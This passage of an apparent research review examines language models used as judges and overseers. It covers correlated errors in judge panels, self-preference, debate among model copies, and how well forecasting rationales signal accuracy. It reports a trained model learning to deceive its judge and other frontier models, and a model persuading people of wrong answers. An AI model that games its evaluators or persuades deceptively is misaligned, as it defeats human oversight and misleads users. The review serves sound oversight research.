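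Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that whether a judge reasons before scoring also affects what models learn from it. They trained judges to imitate the scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, on general requests that have no answer key. Some judges gave a score immediately and others reasoned first. On a fixed test set, the two kinds agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost equally well. But when the judges' scores were used as rewards, models trained with the immediate judges earned rising rewards and falling scores from gpt-oss-120b, while models trained with the reasoning judges earned high scores from both their judges and gpt-oss-120b.

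The high scores were another case of exploitation. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters had learned a systematic way to deceive its judge that also deceived gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. The Llama model won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash on a widely used benchmark, ahead of much stronger models. An arguer therefore doesn't need to be more capable than a judge to exploit it. Good performance on a fixed test also doesn't show that a judge will stay reliable when a model is trained against it, because the test doesn't contain the outputs that training will produce.

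Kenton and colleagues suspect that an arguer trained hard enough will find flaws in any fixed judge, however intelligent, unless something in the process counteracts this. Even Wang's best judge accepted far more wrong answers after training than before, and Liu and colleagues' result with GPT-4.1 suggests the same. Better judges seem to slow and limit exploitation, but none of these experiments found a judge that was immune. None of them varied the judge's quality while holding the arguer's lead over the judge constant, which would be needed to test the two explanations in the case that worries developers most.

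## When the judge is a model trained like the arguer

The trick that Liu and colleagues' Llama model learned also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training, possibly because models from different developers have similar weaknesses. Developers train their models on much of the same text with many of the same methods. A judge that shares the arguer's weaknesses can be right as often as any other judge and still miss that arguer's mistakes.

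Suppose an arguer answers yes-or-no questions and gets 20% of them wrong. The judge works out its own answer to each question, also gets 20% wrong, and accepts the arguer's answer whenever the two agree. If both models have error rate $e$, and the correlation between their errors is $r$, then

$$P(\text{judge wrong}\mid\text{arguer wrong})=e+r(1-e)$$

| Measure | Independent errors ($r=0$) | Overlapping errors ($r=0.8$) |
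|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 80% | 96% |
| Incorrect answers accepted | 20% | 84% |
| Judge accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Likelihood ratio | 4 | 1.1 |

The judge's accuracy doesn't change, because in this example it depends only on how many questions the judge can answer. But when the errors overlap, the judge's approval provides almost no evidence that the arguer is right.

A judge may miss an arguer's error because both models learned the same falsehood or lack the same information. It may also favour an argument written in a style like its own. Finally, the two models may have been trained on similar rewards, for example from human raters who liked confident answers, so that the arguer writes what the judge has learned to approve. Most measurements can't separate these causes because they show only that two models made the same mistake. The causes need different remedies, though.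 Hiding who wrote an answer might reduce a preference for familiar style, but it wouldn't correct a falsehood that both models learned.

### What a second opinion is worth

*Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) measured how much different models' mistakes overlap. It found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable, and that model judges give higher scores to models that resemble them.

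A common response to an unreliable judge is to ask several judges and take a vote. If $K$ judges each have error rate $e$, and any two have error correlation $r$, the share of the panel that is wrong on a question has variance

$$\frac{1}{K}\,e(1-e)\,[1+(K-1)r]$$

For five judges with an error rate of 0.2, the variance is 0.032 if their errors are independent and 0.134 if the correlation is 0.8, compared with 0.16 for a single judge. Dividing $K$ by the term in square brackets gives the number of independent judges with the same variance, here $5/4.2$, or about 1.2. Adding more judges hardly helps, since this number cannot exceed $1/r$, which is 1.25 here.

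The formula describes how much the share of wrong judges varies, not how often the majority is wrong. If five judges are each wrong on 20% of questions and vote independently, the majority is wrong on 5.8%. Suppose instead that all five give one shared verdict on 80% of questions and judge the rest independently. The correlation between their errors is then 0.8, and the majority is wrong on about 17% of questions, only slightly less often than a single judge.

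Three studies estimated these correlations for real panels. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared judges choosing the better of two responses. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel to check labels for online shopping.

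| Panel | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Nine judges from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models, each with two prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 21 judge configurations for shopping labels | 0.36 | 2.6 |

On Kohli's main set of questions, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. If the judges had made the same kinds of mistakes independently, the panel would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, but if their mistakes had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. In contrast, the *SynthAVE* panel did better than every individual judge, so even a panel equivalent to fewer than three independent judges can be useful.

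Choosing judges from different companies may not make them much more independent. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 between three Gemini models. In the shopping panel, however, correlations were higher within model families (0.53) than across them (0.34).

These figures can overstate how many errors models share, because wrong labels in a benchmark look like shared errors. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong, and each judge also makes independent errors on 4% of questions. The judges will appear to be about 92% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.46. The three leading models in the table had 91% to 93% accuracy, so a few wrong labels could account for much of their correlation. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors barely changed the estimate for the ten weaker judges, but the effect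 should be larger for judges that rarely err. Kohli's labels are also open to dispute, because they record what most of 100 people chose, and a third of the questions came from those on which people disagreed most.

### Confident errors that other judges repeat

Sending uncertain cases to a second judge, as the previous sections suggested, improves accuracy only if the second judge is right where the first is wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this with judges of different designs in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. Two typed decision models (Jev and Perplexity's Decider) and three inexpensive language models (from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek) graded the same 5,003 items from seven benchmarks with human judgements.

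The language models repeated Jev's most confident errors in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated the errors too. When Jev passed its uncertain cases to one of the cheaper language models, accuracy was at most 2.7 percentage points higher than the best single judge's, and that gain relied on thresholds chosen using the correct answers.

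But many of these items asked for a rating, such as the quality of a student's essay, and a low rating isn't a factual mistake. On six of the seven sets of ratings, Jev and all three language models gave lower average ratings than people did. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters may have followed conventions that nobody wrote down for the models. If so, the models may have been equally strict without sharing any false belief. Either way, a developer who compared the judges only with one another would not notice that they gave lower ratings than people did.

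### A shared doubt becomes a rule

Judges can also share a tendency to reject correct answers. Yue and Vance (2026) examined what happens when a model trains on such verdicts in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*. Their two main models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, either answered a short factual question or said "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so guessing had a higher expected score than "I don't know" only if the judge was more likely than not to accept the guess.

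At their usual setting, the judges accepted many wrong answers, so the models gained little by admitting ignorance. Yue and Vance therefore made the judges stricter. At the strictest setting, each judge accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers, so it had to reject many right ones, and the judges mostly rejected the same ones. When a given judge rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 61% to 88% of the time, compared with 16% to 36% of the time when that judge accepted the answer.

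Strict judges would reject some of the same answers by chance. Given the published rejection rates, independent judges would have an overlap of about 32% where the study found 61%, and about 64% where it found 88%. The overlap beyond chance is large, and most of it isn't explained by judges not knowing the answers. On one set of questions, the Qwen judge could itself answer 67% to 81% of the questions on which it had rejected a right answer.

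The clearest example concerns the capitals of former states. Llama answered twelve such training questions correctly, but the strict Qwen judge rejected eleven of the answers. The judge gave "Rome" for the Roman Republic a 96% probability of being correct, but its threshold for accepting an answer was just above 98%. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 former capitals it could name before training, although none of these had appeared in training. It refused to name only 1% of the present-day capitals in the test. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama named 94% of the refused capitals correctly.

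To check that the twelve verdicts caused this, Yue and Vance copied a judge's verdicts onto the training questions and changed only those twelve. They used a more lenient setting, at which the judge accepted as many answers as the answer key marked correct. Llama refused 5% of questions about unseen former capitals when all twelve training answers were accepted and 90% when all twelve were rejected.

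Using a panel of five judges didn't help. A majority rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the resulting models refused to answer on 85% and 95% of the former capitals they knew. The judges' strictness accounts for part of this loss. When the researchers rejected right answers at random, models that abstained about as often as those from the strict judges refused to answer on 19% and 50% of the former capitals.

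The judges' knowledge of individual answers hardly carried over to new questions. Even with an answer key or a much stronger judge, training corrected only about one extra answer in a hundred. When a judge mistakenly rewarded wrong answers, only 9% of the effect carried over to new questions.

In the mathematics experiments, by contrast, models learned to win approval for wrong answers to new problems. This is probably because a model could win approval again with an orderly solution that contains an arithmetic mistake, but after giving a wrong capital, it has nothing to reuse on the next question. Yue and Vance found that the form of an answer does carry over. When a grader rewarded long answers, models gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs.

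The experiment covers only short factual questions and fairly small models. One attempt to find the same effect on another task was inconclusive because the judges' rejections there didn't concentrate on particular categories.

### Preferring familiar answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs above equally good ones by others. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) reported that models could often recognise text they had written. Making a model better at this also strengthened its preference for its own text, which suggests that familiarity affects a judge's ratings in addition to any effect of shared beliefs.

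In later measurements, this preference varied between models in size and even in direction. *UDA* (2025) compared how judges scored their own answers with how other judges scored them. On a widely used set of difficult requests, the differences ranged from −38% to +90%, so some judges scored their own answers lower than other judges did. On a second set, the differences ranged from −21% to +56%.

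Knowing who wrote an answer can also affect a judge's verdict. According to *UDA*, showing the authors' real names weakens self-preference in large models and strengthens it in small ones. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that naming an author can bias a judge in either direction. A developer can remove the names, but the judge may still recognise an author's style.

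A judge that prefers its own answers isn't necessarily biased, because those answers may be better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) studies this question. Suppose a judge compares its own answers with another model's on 100 questions where exactly one of the two is right. Its own answer is right on 70 questions, but it chooses that answer on 85, so at least 15 of its choices are wrong.

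| | Judge's own answer is right | Other model's answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Judge chooses its own answer | 68 | 17 |
| Judge chooses the other answer | 2 | 13 |

The judge chooses its own answer in 85 cases. That answer is correct in 68 of them and wrong in the other 17, which are in the right-hand column. Those 17 are the problem, because they are more than half of the cases where the judge's own answer is wrong. From the total of 85 alone, we couldn't distinguish this judge from one that chose its own answer in all 70 cases where it was right and in only 15 where it was wrong.

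*Beyond the Surface* (2025) tries to remove the justified part by comparing the judge's scores with trusted, or "gold", judgements of the same answers:

$$\text{bias}=\text{judge's score for its own answers}-\text{gold score for the same answers}$$

This is better than comparing the judge's scores for its own and other models' answers, because that comparison counts any real difference in quality as bias. But the result depends on the gold judgements. If they came from models with the same biases as the judge, the bias would cancel out and the judge would appear fair.

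Even the 17 bad choices might have come from errors the judge shared with the arguer rather than from the arguer's style. A model that gives a wrong answer usually also rates that answer as correct, so it might choose it however it was worded. An experimenter could test this by having another model reword each answer without changing its content. If the judge still preferred the same answers, shared errors would be the more likely cause; otherwise, familiar style would be.

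A style familiar to the judge shouldn't favour either side much in a debate between two copies of one model, but it can affect whether the judge accepts a single answer.

### When the judge changes along with the arguer

If the same model argues and judges, training the arguer also changes the judge. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small Gemma 4 model this way on 156 moral dilemmas from four classic works of literature. The model argued each dilemma from an assigned point of view, such as utilitarianism. It wrote eight arguments, compared every pair in both orders, and learned from its own verdicts on which argument was better.

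The researchers tested the judge on 15,000 pairs of arguments written by people. It gave no consistent preference on 33.5% of the pairs before training and 47.3% after. In most of these cases, its verdict changed when the arguments swapped places. On the pairs that both versions could decide, training did not noticeably reduce the judge's agreement with human ratings, which stayed at about 82%.

The arguer also began to use "must" and "should" more often, the features of its language that the reward favoured most. Nearly all its changes in style went in the same direction whichever moral framework it had to defend, so it seems to have learned a tone that its judge rewarded rather than a particular moral view.

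The model became more consistent as a moral adviser, although it had become less consistent as a judge. On ambiguous dilemmas, reversing the order of the options changed its answer 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it accepted a user's questionable framing in 7.5% of cases, up from 5.2%. A developer who checked only consistency would have thought that the model's moral judgement had improved.

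None of the runs used a fixed judge, as De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues point out, so the results can't show whether sharing weights caused these changes. Training with a separate judge that rewarded argument quality might have produced the same tone, just as Wang's models learned to exploit frozen judges. But sharing weights does make a rising acceptance rate harder for the developer to interpret, because it could mean that the arguments have improved, that they exploit the judge better, or that the judge has become more lenient.

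Similar training doesn't always make judges' errors more alike. Hossain and colleagues gave three open models the same kind of reinforcement learning on preferences and used each with two prompts. The average correlation between the judges' errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. The training changed only small modules added to the models, so this is weak evidence about the much more extensive training that commercial models receive. But it counts against the idea that a shared training method alone explains the high correlations among the leading models.

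### Discussion among copies

A panel can discuss a case before deciding, so a judge who notices an error can in principle tell the others. Carro and colleagues ran such discussions among judges with assigned beliefs. The uniform panels contained only copies of Claude Sonnet 4. The mixed panels drew on five models, and each judge also received a persona with its own demographic details. The table shows how often a judge in the minority changed its answer when the panel didn't have to reach a consensus.

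| Panel | Correct minority judges who gave up their answer | Incorrect minority judges who adopted the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 copies | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| 7 copies | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| 3 mixed judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| 7 mixed judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Mixing the judges reversed the pattern with both three and seven judges, but the difference between panels of copies and mixed panels was statistically significant only with seven (p < 0.001; p = 0.21 with three).

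Pressure from the majority seems to explain many of the changes among copies. In panels of three, 25.1% of minority judges changed their answer during the discussion, compared with 8.2% of majority judges. When the panel had to agree, 53.8% of minority judges and 5.1% of majority judges did. Requiring agreement also reduced accuracy from 92.6% to 81.9% in panels where most judges had started out correct.

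Discussion raised the accuracy of the mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%. Panels of seven copies went from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change that could be due to chance. Besides being more varied, the mixed panels included four models that had all been more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4 when they judged the debates alone without an assigned belief. These better judges may partly explain why the mixed panels did better, and the personas may also have had an effect of their own.

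There is also evidence that variety among judges isn't enough. In *SLMJury*, discussion lowered accuracy both in panels of different models and in panels of one model run at different levels of randomness. Those judges could see the correct answer, so they had to compare two answers rather than find an error themselves.

### The case for a similar judge

A judge has to understand an argument to benefit from it, and a model similar to the arguer is more likely to understand a technical objection and be able to check it. In Elasky and colleagues' follow-up, for example, when there was no critic, the model that had written the arguments judged solutions much better than a weaker Qwen model did. The judge that held up best in Wang's experiments also came from the same Qwen family as the models being trained.

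Making a panel more independent can also reduce its accuracy if it means adding weaker judges. Hossain and colleagues compared the panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 with a mixed panel of eleven strong and weak models. By the formula, the mixed panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges and the three-model panel to 1.4. On one benchmark, the three-model panel's majority was still right more often, 93.3% of the time compared with 91.5%. On a safety benchmark, where the three leading models were much less accurate, the mixed panel's majority was right more often, 71.3% of the time compared with 68.0%.

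Yue and Vance tested the extreme case of similarity, in which a model grades itself without an outside judge. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each question. If at least 20 agreed, training rewarded that answer; otherwise, it rewarded only "I don't know". On average, this did almost as well as training with an answer key, and the two models refused to answer only 9% and 11% of the questions about former capitals they knew. Because the model's own votes determined the rewards, it could not pick up an outside judge's doubts about former states.

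The method failed where the model was confidently wrong. On one set of questions, the Qwen model's answers were right only half the time even when 29 of its 32 samples agreed. With the threshold at 20, training often rewarded mistakes, and the model scored 3.4 points lower than the one trained with the answer key. A higher threshold fixed this, but choosing one requires some questions with known answers.

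A judge similar to the arguer may do little harm when the arguer can already answer correctly or has low confidence in its answer. It is least useful when the arguer is confidently wrong. Developers who train a model to argue persuasively have particular reason to worry about these mistakes, because there is no uncertainty for an opponent or judge to notice.

### Separating similarity from ability

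In most of these studies, the judges that resembled the arguer, or one another, also differed in ability. A crossed comparison would separate the two. It needs an arguer and a judge from each of two model families, A and B, with each judge assessing both arguers. Let $f_{AB}$ be the false acceptance rate when the judge from family A assesses the arguer from family B. The effect of similarity is then

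$$\frac{f_{AA}+f_{BB}}{2}-\frac{f_{AB}+f_{BA}}{2}$$

If judge A is more lenient than judge B, both $f_{AA}$ and $f_{AB}$ rise, and the difference in leniency cancels out. The same happens if one arguer's mistakes are more convincing to both judges. A positive result would mean that judges are especially likely to miss errors from their own family. The experimenter would also have to compare how often the judges accept correct answers, because accepting more of everything from one's own family is a different bias from missing its mistakes.

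Some of the experiments described here make part of this comparison, but none makes all of it. Wang used judges from several families but trained only Qwen models. Yue and Vance trained a Qwen model and a Llama model with a Qwen judge, but had no Llama judge. Carro and colleagues changed the judges' ability and personas together in their mixed panels, and every debater was a copy of Claude.

A developer could run the basic version on any set of questions with known answers. To find out whether similarity also makes a judge easier to exploit, the developer would have to train each arguer against each judge and repeat the measurement during training.

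## Whether convincing rationales accompany accurate forecasts

In most of the experiments described so far, someone knew the correct answer before the arguing began. Nobody knows whether a forecast event will happen, and the outcome doesn't depend on what readers think of the forecaster's reasoning. Forecasters also choose the probability they defend, and usually nobody argues against them, so the reader is in much the same position as the judge in open consultancy. Forecasting tournaments have collected tens of thousands of forecasts with written rationales, so researchers can check whether forecasts with convincing rationales were more accurate.

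### How much one outcome reveals

Outcomes depend partly on chance. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. One forecaster reasons well and says 70%, and another reasons badly and says 40%.

| Forecast | Brier score if the event happens (70%) | Brier score if it doesn't (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.30 |

The better forecast gets the worse score three times in ten. Averaging over many questions makes this less likely. Over ten unrelated questions of this kind, the better forecaster has the better average score 85% of the time, and over fifty, about 99% of the time.

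Chance also limits how closely any feature of a rationale can correlate with accuracy. Suppose half of forecasters always say 0.7 on such questions and the other half always say 0.4. A forecast's accuracy is its Brier score compared with that of a crowd forecast of 0.55. Even if a reader could tell the two groups apart perfectly, their judgements would correlate at only about 0.31 with the accuracy of single forecasts. If each forecaster's accuracy were averaged over ten questions, the correlation would be about 0.72. A correlation of 0.2 for single forecasts can therefore be a respectable result, and a higher correlation with forecasters' average accuracy doesn't mean that the reader is more perceptive.

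### Earlier studies of forecasters' language

Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, studied Good Judgment Open, a public website where people give probabilities for world events and can explain them. They analysed 55,099 forecasts with explanations by 2,284 people and ranked the people by Brier score, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions. They then trained classifiers to tell good forecasters from bad ones by their writing alone. The classifiers were right about 70% of the time when telling the best 500 forecasters from the worst 500. For the best 1,000 and worst 1,000, who made up most of the sample, the best classifier was right 65% of the time.

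The best 500 forecasters wrote longer explanations than the worst 500, with an average of 69 words and punctuation marks compared with 47. They also used more numbers, quoted outside sources more often, referred to past events more, and expressed more uncertainty and less emotion.

A short explanation can be as informative about a forecaster's skill as the score on a single forecast, because single outcomes are so noisy. Zong and colleagues had a model rank new forecasters by their first explanation only. Of the 100 people it ranked highest, 67% were in the better half of forecasters, compared with 62% when the researchers ranked people by the Brier score of their first forecast. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the explanation is available before the event, while the Brier score can be calculated only afterward.

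Zong and colleagues also compared forecasts by the same person. They used about 16,000 notes on company earnings by 19 financial analysts, and separated each analyst's more accurate predictions from the less accurate ones. The more accurate predictions came with fewer uncertain statements, the opposite of the pattern on Good Judgment Open. The researchers suggest that people are more often right when they feel sure, while good forecasters are more tentative in general. If so, a reader should lean towards the more tentative of two unfamiliar forecasters, but towards the more definite of two forecasts by the same analyst. However, the two findings come from different fields, and 19 analysts are too few to test the idea properly.

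In *What Do Forecasting Rationales Reveal about Thinking Patterns of Top Geopolitical Forecasters?* (2022), Christopher Karvetski and other researchers used a classifier to detect whether a forecaster compared the question with similar past cases, known as taking the outside view, or reasoned only from the details of the case. Use of comparison cases was among the strongest correlates of a forecaster's accuracy.

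### A score built from sixty reasoning patterns

In 2026, Karvetski and colleagues extended this approach to sixty patterns. Their data came from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. They kept each forecaster's first rationale on each yes-or-no question if it had at least ten words. Many shorter rationales were stock phrases, such as "Affirming prior forecast", which appeared more than 37,000 times. This left 55,463 rationales with a median length of 35 words.

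GPT-4o scored every rationale on every pattern, giving 0 if the pattern was absent, 1 if the evidence for it was partial and 2 if the evidence was clear. One pattern is statistical reasoning, such as working out how often similar events happened in the past. Another is oversimplifying a complex situation. The researchers wrote down in advance whether they expected each pattern to accompany better or worse forecasts. More than 90% of the patterns that clearly correlated with accuracy did so in the expected direction.

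The researchers then combined the pattern scores into one number for each rationale. If $x_{ik}$ is the score of rationale $i$ on pattern $k$, the composite score is

$$\hat{y}_i=\beta_0+\sum_k \beta_k x_{ik}$$

They chose the weights $\beta_k$ by a method called LASSO, which minimises

$$\sum_i (y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2+\lambda\sum_k|\beta_k|$$

where $y_i$ is the measured accuracy of the forecast and $\lambda$ sets a penalty on large weights. The penalty reduces many weights to zero, so that only the more useful patterns count. To avoid testing the weights on the data that produced them, the researchers fitted them to four fifths of the questions and predicted accuracy on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had covered every question.

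The composite correlated with accuracy at $r=.19$ for single forecasts and $r=.51$ for forecasters. The forecaster correlation is based on 1,770 season-long records, each with rationales on at least ten questions. Older text measures, combined in the same way, had correlations of .06 and .39. When Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the rationales instead of GPT-4o, the composite's correlations were .15 and .54, so the result doesn't depend on one model.

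The composite shows how much information about accuracy a rationale contains, while readers' ratings show how much of that information people pick up. The composite's weights come from outcomes, and nobody checked whether the patterns it scores highly convince readers, so it does not measure persuasiveness.

In the composite for single forecasts, a rationale's agreement with the stated probability had the largest positive weight, and extreme confidence had the largest negative weight. Yet calling an outcome inevitable or impossible also had a positive weight, though it seems much like extreme confidence. Each weight depends on which other patterns are in the formula, so the weights are a poor guide to how a forecaster should write.

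Past performance is still the best way to judge a forecaster. Karvetski and colleagues found that accuracy in one season correlated at .70 with accuracy in the next, while the composite correlated at .55. The average size of a forecaster's updates predicted accuracy about as well as the composite, and forecasters who made smaller updates tended to be more accurate. A rationale is therefore most useful when the forecaster is new. For single forecasts, the composite predicted accuracy slightly better than the forecaster's record did (correlations of .16 and .13).

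### What readers' ratings add

In the tournament's last season, some rationales also appeared as tips on a parallel platform, where forecasters who had already answered the same questions rated each tip's usefulness from 1 to 5. They followed a checklist of good forecasting practice from their training. Karvetski and colleagues compared these ratings with the composite, whose weights were fitted to earlier seasons, on 5,190 rationales that had at least three ratings each.

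They repeated the comparison with data from a 2025 team forecasting experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute. Participants forecast numbers instead of yes-or-no events, giving a median estimate and a range that should contain the result half the time. Readers rated how helpful each rationale was for updating their own forecasts. The composite used the same weights as in the old tournament.

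A correlation doesn't directly show how often the better-looking rationale comes with the better forecast. If ratings and accuracy followed a joint normal distribution with correlation $r$, the better-rated of two rationales would accompany the more accurate forecast with probability

$$P=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

Forecast scores don't follow that distribution exactly, so the percentages in the table are approximate. They also apply to rationales picked at random, which will usually be about different questions.

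| Data | Number compared | Human ratings | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, single forecasts | 5,190 | .07 (52%) | .23 (57%) |
| Tournament, forecasters | 141 | .40 (63%) | .50 (67%) |
| 2025 experiment, single forecasts | 42,809 | .19 (56%) | .16 (55%) |
| 2025 experiment, forecasters | 2,221 | .33 (61%) | .46 (65%) |

In the tournament, the forecast with the better-rated rationale was the more accurate one 52% of the time, barely better than chance. That corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 in the terms used for two-sided debates.

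The raters' scores had little to do with which forecasts were accurate, and disagreement among the raters explains little of this. Two raters' scores for the same rationales correlated at only 0.33 on average, but each rationale had about 11 ratings. By the standard formula for the reliability of an average, a mean of 11 such ratings has a reliability of about 0.85, so the raters did share a view of which rationales were good.

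The composite also had an unfair advantage over the human raters, because GPT-4o saw both the probability and the rationale, while the raters saw only the rationale. They couldn't check whether the two agreed, which was the pattern with the largest weight in the composite. A reader who gets both, like the reader of an analyst's memo, might do better than these raters.

For forecasters, the tournament's difference between correlations of .40 and .50 could be due to chance ($p=.097$), since only 141 people had enough rated rationales. When the researchers included all 409 forecasters with at least one rated rationale, the correlations were .26 for human ratings and .42 for the composite, and the difference was clearly significant.

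Readers did better in the 2025 experiment. Their ratings were more informative than the composite about single forecasts, by a small but statistically significant margin, though the composite was still more informative about forecasters. The two datasets differed in many ways, including the raters, their instructions, the kind of question and the scoring method, so we can't tell what made the ratings more informative.

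GPT-4o's training data could have included the outcomes of events from 2011 to 2015, so the model might have given higher scores to rationales whose conclusions proved correct. But the composite worked nearly as well on the 2025 questions, which resolved more than a year after the training data ended.

### Long rationales and good forecasters

The tournament's raters tended to rate longer rationales higher, with average ratings correlating at .62 with the square root of the word count. Taking the square root keeps a few very long rationales from dominating the result. Only a factual style correlated more strongly with the ratings, at .64. In the full set of tournament rationales, the same measure of length had almost no correlation with forecast accuracy. In the 2025 experiment, length correlated with readers' ratings at .53, more strongly than any of the reasoning patterns did.

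When Karvetski and colleagues predicted the tournament ratings from length and all the reasoning patterns together, length had the largest weight. When they predicted accuracy the same way, length had a small negative weight. This suggests that raters favored longer rationales not just for the additional facts and analysis they can contain. But no one tested whether padding a rationale raised its rating, so this is weaker evidence of a length bias than the experiments with model judges.

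Forecasters who wrote more were somewhat more accurate over a season ($r=.24$), as they were on Good Judgment Open. People who put more effort into forecasting probably write more and also forecast better. If so, a long rationale is evidence that its author forecasts well, but little evidence that this particular forecast is better than the author's others.

Raters correctly judged whether many other features were signs of a better or worse forecast. They gave higher ratings to concrete, factual rationales, which went with better forecasts, and lower ratings to vague ones, which went with worse forecasts. Their main mistake was in how much they counted each feature. Extreme confidence had the largest weight of any pattern in predicting inaccurate forecasts but almost no weight in predicting the ratings.

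### Why weak forecasts are easier to spot

Karvetski and colleagues sorted the tournament forecasts into nine equal groups by composite score. They measured accuracy as the crowd's Brier score minus the forecaster's, so a negative number means the forecaster did worse than the crowd. The lowest group averaged −0.13 and the third-lowest −0.04. Accuracy rose by only 0.01 from the lowest to the highest of the middle three groups, and by 0.02 across the top three.

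Human ratings of the rationales followed the same pattern in the tournament. Accuracy improved from −0.10 in the lowest-rated group to −0.05 in the third-lowest, with no significant differences within the middle or top thirds. A reader could use the ratings to discard some weak forecasts, but had little reason to prefer a forecast with an excellent rationale to one with a decent rationale. This also limits the gain from using rationales to choose which forecasts to aggregate.

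Part of the reason may be arithmetic. When the crowd is roughly right, a forecaster can do much worse than the crowd but only slightly better. For example, if the crowd says 0.2 and that is the true probability, a forecaster who says 0.9 will do worse than the crowd by 0.49 on average, and no forecaster can expect to do better.

Another likely reason is that some mistakes are visible in the text. A forecaster may admit to guessing, or explain why an event is unlikely and then give it a high probability. Readers have more trouble telling from a rationale that a forecaster was right. A well-organised explanation may rest on an outdated fact or leave out the deciding one, and a reader who doesn't know the subject will miss this.

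The pattern was weaker for forecasters, whose accuracy kept rising with the composite through the middle and top thirds, though more slowly. In the 2025 experiment, human ratings also distinguished more accurate individual forecasts from less accurate ones across the whole range, so readers can sometimes do more than identify the worst.

### Better-looking rationales without better forecasts

These results are correlations, so they don't show that someone who adopts the reasoning patterns will forecast better. The old tournament offers a partial test, because its organisers randomly assigned some forecasters to training in probability. The training taught them to make comparisons with past cases, average several estimates, and avoid common errors such as overconfidence.

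Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 trained newcomers with 199 untrained ones. The trained group wrote longer rationales (42.5 words against 29.0) that used more statistics, facts and recommended practices, even after the researchers adjusted for length. But the two groups were almost equally accurate, at −0.12 and −0.13 on a scale where zero is average and higher is better.

The trained group looked more accurate in one of the three seasons, but the difference wasn't significant, and a sample of this size could miss a small benefit. Still, the comparison shows that rationales can improve by the standards of both readers and researchers while the forecasts hardly change. If forecasters knew that a composite score would decide whose forecasts counted, they would have a reason to imitate the patterns it rewards, whereas the published correlations come from people who weren't trying to do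 that.

### From ratings to changes of belief

Ratings of usefulness or helpfulness measure persuasion only indirectly. A reader may rate a rationale highly because it is thorough but keep the same forecast, or change the forecast because of a single fact in an otherwise poor rationale. The tournament's raters could revise their forecasts after reading each tip, but the 2026 analysis used only the ratings.

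*Assessing Objective Recommendation Quality through Political Forecasting* (Schwartz, Rouhizadeh and colleagues, 2017) separately measured how highly readers rated a comment, whether it influenced their forecasts, and whether it improved them. Length strongly predicted these kinds of quality, though models using other features of the text did better. Readers were biased towards comments about business dealings and material things, which were no more useful by the objective measures. Comments that improved forecasts tended to use more subordinate conjunctions, which Schwartz and colleagues took as a sign of more complex sentences.

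In the first experiment of *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions drawn from sets on trivia, illusions and forecasts. Before answering each question, most participants chatted about it with a persuader, who was either a person earning a bonus for success or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the correct or the incorrect answer.

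| Persuader | Chose the correct answer when the persuader argued for it | Chose the incorrect answer when the persuader argued for it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, all questions | 88.6% | 45.7% | 1.9 |
| People, all questions | 85.1% | 35.4% | 2.4 |
| People, without forecasting questions | 89.8% | 28.2% | 3.2 |

Quiz takers were much more likely to follow truthful advice than deceptive advice, but this doesn't show that true arguments were more convincing. People who took the quiz alone were right about 70% of the time, so without hearing any argument they would have agreed with a truthful persuader on about 70% of the questions and with a deceptive one on about 30%, a ratio of about 2.4. Human persuaders barely changed that ratio, and Claude lowered it. Claude was better than people at both truthful and deceptive persuasion, but its lead was larger for deception (10 percentage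 points) than for truthful persuasion (3 points).

The last row of the table suggests that people were less able to resist deception on forecasting questions. If those questions made up about a third of the quiz, the published averages imply that participants followed human persuaders on them about 76% of the time when the advice was truthful and 50% when it was deceptive, a ratio of only about 1.5. This calculation is rough, but the direction makes sense, because people can't check advice about a future event against a remembered answer, as they sometimes can with trivia.

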